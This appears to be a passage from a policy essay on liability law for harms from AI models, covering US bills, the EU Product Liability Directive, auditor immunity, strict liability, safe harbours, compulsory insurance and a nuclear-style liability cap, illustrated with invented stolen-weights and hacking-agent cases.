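The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.

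This would help in the break-in case, because the existing statute lets hacking victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion. The statute requires an intentional break-in by a person, and the bill would replace that requirement with recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards. The sponsors should check the sentence in the statute that bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, because developers will cite it unless the bill says it doesn't apply.

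The bill helps the hospital less, because the criminals were running the model and the lab could argue that its safeguards had been reasonable until the criminals removed them.

The AI LEAD Act of September 2025, from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals sue in federal court. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists four grounds for a suit: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. The bill would settle whether software is a product, but not whether poor protection of a model's weights is a defect. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that a March 2026 draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

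Trahan is addressing damages separately from her FRONTIER Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Separating the two subjects may make each bill easier to pass, but it could also leave the country with security duties and no matching right to compensation.

### The EU's new product rules

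The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they do have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective. When judging whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, a court must consider the safety requirements that apply to it, including those on cybersecurity. If the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes a defect. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. Compliance with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

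The directive is also much clearer than American law about crimes by third parties. Under the directive, a company is no less liable to the victim when someone else's act contributed to the damage, so a manufacturer whose product has a security hole cannot avoid liability by blaming the hacker who exploited it.

These rules probably don't apply to the AI lab in the hospital case, although they seem ideal for it. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market, and the thieves stole their copy. The families would have a stronger claim against the maker of the software through which the criminals entered the hospital's network, if that software was defective. The directive may therefore shift the loss to a company that had nothing to do with the theft.

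The directive also compensates only individuals, so neither the hospital group nor the hacked software company could claim. Individuals can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless they use it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Copying data neither destroys nor corrupts it, so most of the hacked company's customers would get nothing under the directive, though they might still have a claim under the GDPR.

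Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a model can become liable as its manufacturer. Gomes therefore counts the directive among the tools against people who remove a model's safeguards. It works against a business that sells the altered model, but not against criminals, because they won't appear in court.

A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more in these cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover fault-based claims by companies as well as people. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a firm's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims over AI now depend on the national rules of each of the 27 member states.

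This table gives each claimant's probable result against the AI lab.

| Claimant | US negligence law | SAFE AI draft, as described | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' families | Arguable, if the court sees the attack as foreseeable | Only if the developer's intention counts | Probably not |
| Hospital group | Arguable, mainly for damaged property | Only if the developer's intention counts | No |
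| Pharmacies | No | Doubtful | No |
| Hacked software company | Fair chance for damaged systems, doubtful for other costs | Probably yes | No |
| The software company's customers | Only if they suffer actual harm | Possibly | Only for destroyed or corrupted private data |

### Dividing the loss

Several careless companies may have contributed to one attack. Suppose the hospital group proves $100 million in recoverable losses, but the criminals cannot be found. Suppose the jury also blames the cloud company that stored the weights for ignoring an alarm, and the hospital group for skipping a software update.

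| Party | Share of fault | If each defendant owes only its own share | If each defendant owes the whole award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 50% | Pay nothing | Pay nothing |
| AI lab | 30% | Pays $30m | Pays $63.3m |
| Cloud company | 15% | Pays $15m | Pays $31.7m |
| Hospital group | 5% | Bears $55m | Bears $5m |

The last column assumes that the lab and the cloud company split the $95 million award two to one, in proportion to their fault. If the lab were bankrupt, the cloud company could owe all of it, depending on the state. California makes each defendant liable for all of a victim's economic losses but only for its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

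Juries can assign more blame to the party that failed to stop a crime than to the criminals. In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey 68% responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the terrorists 32%. New York's highest court overturned the result in 2011, but on the ground that the authority had immunity as a public body.

Contracts then change what the defendants owe one another. Cloud companies commonly cap their liability to a customer at about a year's fees. This limit hardly matters to a lab that spends $2 billion a year on computing. But a lab that spends $10 million a year might be unable to recover most of the cloud company's $31.7 million share if it had to pay the hospital first.

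Neither of the invented cases involves a deployer, meaning a business that runs the lab's model for its own purposes. If a bank had been running the agent that broke into the software company, the bank would be a natural defendant, even if its contract let it seek reimbursement from the lab. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that had not modified or misused the system could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. This rule sensibly directs the claim at the company that built the agent, but it would make less sense if the deployer had given the agent far more access than it needed.

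### Auditors

The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed IVO immune from any federal or state claim over losses when a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed became real. The only exception is for death or serious injury that results from wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A power company that lost $3 billion in equipment therefore could not sue an IVO, even over a dishonest report. An IVO that followed the rules could not, by definition, be guilty of wilful misconduct.

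The drafters granted immunity because an IVO might earn a few million dollars from a client whose model could cause $50 billion in damage, and no sensible firm would accept that work if it could owe the whole amount. But an IVO depends on the developer for its fees, and immunity removes one of the few pressures on it to work carefully. Capping its liability for careless work at, say, ten times its fee would keep some of that pressure.

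Two features of the immunity look accidental. The immunity covers only catastrophic risks, so an IVO could be sued if its careless report contributed to a $900 million loss but not if it contributed to a $2 billion loss. The firm that performs the yearly compliance audit gets no immunity, although its job is narrower.

### Whether liability should depend on fault

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, and they could sue as a class. The bill would also void contracts that make somebody else reimburse the developer. The institute argues that this would push developers to make their models safe before release.

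The argument is especially strong for security. Victims can't see a lab's access logs, and under strict liability they don't need to. The lab knows its own weaknesses best, and it would have a reason to fix even those that no court would have noticed. It would also have to consider whether to train or keep a dangerous model at all, a decision that negligence cases seldom examine.

The institute's second model bill uses product liability, which is milder. Its list of factors for judging whether a model is defective includes "safety and security protocols". The Future of Life Institute explains that the developer would remain responsible for a model that someone else altered unless the alteration was both substantial and unforeseeable. Thieves predictably remove safeguards, so a court might well hold the lab in the hospital case responsible under this bill.

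The main weakness of strict liability is that no company can pay more than it has. The lab described earlier could spend $20 million a year on better access controls and cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.4%. Society would gain far more from the controls than they cost, but a lab with $3 billion in assets can lose only $3 billion.

| Lab's assets | Strict liability: yearly cost without controls | Strict liability: with controls | Negligence: without controls | Negligence: with controls |
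|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3bn | $30m | $32m | $30m | $20m |
| $10bn | $100m | $60m | $100m | $20m |

The $10 billion lab buys the controls under either rule, but the $3 billion lab buys them only under negligence law, where having them frees it from liability altogether. Under strict liability, it could still lose everything in the remaining 0.4% of years, so the controls save it $18 million, which is less than their $20 million cost.

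This result depends on the table's assumption that victims always win against a careless lab. If they could prove carelessness only half the time, the $3 billion lab would expect to pay $15 million without the controls and would not buy them under negligence law either. Victims may succeed even less often than that, because it is hard to trace a stolen model or see inside a lab.

Critics also expect strict liability to drive out small developers, who would owe as much as large companies for the same disaster but have less money to pay. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a firm that cannot cover the harm it might cause leaves others to bear the cost, and a model stolen from a small firm is no less dangerous. But a careful small lab could close because no insurer knew how to price its risk. Developers of open-weight models would be especially exposed, since they cannot control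 what others do with a model once it is published.

Strict liability therefore makes most sense for harm done with weights that a large developer failed to keep secret, along with a requirement that the developer be able to pay damages. For other developers, presuming negligence unless the developer proves otherwise would be a fairer start. The European ruling on the Bulgarian tax agency already puts the burden of proof on the defendant in a similar way.

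### Safe harbours

A safe harbour shields a firm from some liability if it follows a named standard. Ohio passed one for data breaches in 2018. It gives a business a defence to negligence-type claims if the business creates and follows a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Utah followed in 2021 with a law that withholds the defence if the business actually knew of the threat that caused the breach and did not act in reasonable time.

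Both laws concern personal information, so neither would protect the lab in the hospital case. An AI version of Ohio's law would also need more precise standards. The relevant control in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to disable a departing employee's access within a period the organisation chooses. A lab that had chosen 30 days would have complied, and the families of the three dead patients would have no claim. Utah's exception wouldn't help them unless somebody had warned the lab about the old password.

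An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers far more broadly. A developer would not have been liable for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, if it had published certain reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. According to text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer could meet the safety-protocol requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's code or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

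This rewards paperwork in the cases where the harm is greatest. A lab that carelessly left an old password active would be liable for three deaths but not for 300. The EU code at least contains real security measures, but under the clause a developer only has to agree to be bound by it, which is easier than maintaining good security.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a narrower federal proposal from 2025, offered developers a liability shield if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). It concerned errors made when professionals such as doctors use AI for their clients, so it would not cover the theft of model weights.

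The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a blueprint for federal AI rules, sees liability for severe harm "with no blanket safe harbor" as the provision that would attach consequences to the other duties. It notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves the workable standard for later.

A modest safe harbour would still be useful because it would give labs a reason to exceed the legal minimum. It should require proof of results, such as an outside team's failed attempt to copy the weights under SL3 conditions, and lapse after a year. It should protect the lab only from punitive damages, the extra sums juries award as punishment, so that victims could still recover their losses.

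### Compulsory insurance

Insurance addresses the problem of limited assets. Suppose the law made the $3 billion lab buy $10 billion of cover, and the insurer charged the expected payout. The premium would be $100 million a year without the better access controls and $40 million with them. Spending $20 million on the controls would therefore cut the lab's premium by $60 million. This incentive depends on the insurer checking that the controls exist. Because the insurer would pay the claims, it has a reason to inspect the lab far more closely than a yearly auditor might.

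That much cover is not yet available. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on standards and share incident data. For now, most AI risk falls under what they call silent coverage, meaning ordinary policies that don't mention AI or charge a premium for it. Insurers have begun to resolve the uncertainty about whether these policies apply by writing exclusions for AI.

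Insurers have reason to be cautious because they normally set prices from past losses, and AI changes too fast for old figures to be a good guide. Losses may also arrive together, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. One flaw or one stolen model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. A fire insurer can spread its risk over many towns, but spreading the risk from a widely used model is much harder.

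Insurance may also not fully cover theft by a foreign state. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. A lab that lost its weights to an intelligence service might therefore have no cover for the worst consequences, and might spend years arguing with its insurer about who the attackers were.

Hospitals and other likely targets can buy their own insurance, which pays faster than a lawsuit. The insurer may then take over the victim's claim and sue the lab. But unless those lawsuits usually succeeded, the hospital's premiums would still be higher because of other people's carelessness.

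### A cap with a public backstop

A legislature can arrange compensation for disasters that no company could pay for, as Congress did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the Act, operators carry $500 million of private insurance for each large American reactor. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress promises to consider what more to do.

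In exchange for the cap on their liability, nuclear companies must give up several defences after a serious release of radiation, including the argument that someone else's unforeseeable act caused the accident. If an AI model were stolen, barring the company from making that argument could help victims more than any new right to sue.

Sharing liability across the industry would be harder in AI because there are fewer companies to contribute. Nuclear operators can raise their $16 billion by splitting it across more than 90 reactors. If the five or so largest AI developers had to raise $15 billion after a disaster, each would owe about $3 billion. The largest could probably pay, but the company at fault might be bankrupt by then, and its rivals would have to cover its share.

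Shared payments have the benefit of giving each company a reason to care about the others' security. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. AI labs that faced a $3 billion bill for a competitor's stolen weights might be equally keen to inspect one another.

A cap also amounts to a subsidy. In the $50 billion example, a $15 billion cap would leave $35 billion to victims or taxpayers, and the industry would have no financial reason to prevent that part of the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest covering the worst AI disasters through a developer-owned mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. The government could charge each developer a yearly fee for the backstop based on the security level it had proved, so that a lab at SL4 would pay much less than one at SL2.

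Congress would have to decide in advance whether such a scheme covered theft by a foreign state. Price-Anderson excludes acts of war but can cover terrorism. A loosely worded war exclusion in an AI scheme could leave victims without compensation in the case security experts fear most, in which an intelligence service steals a model and someone else later uses it to attack the public.
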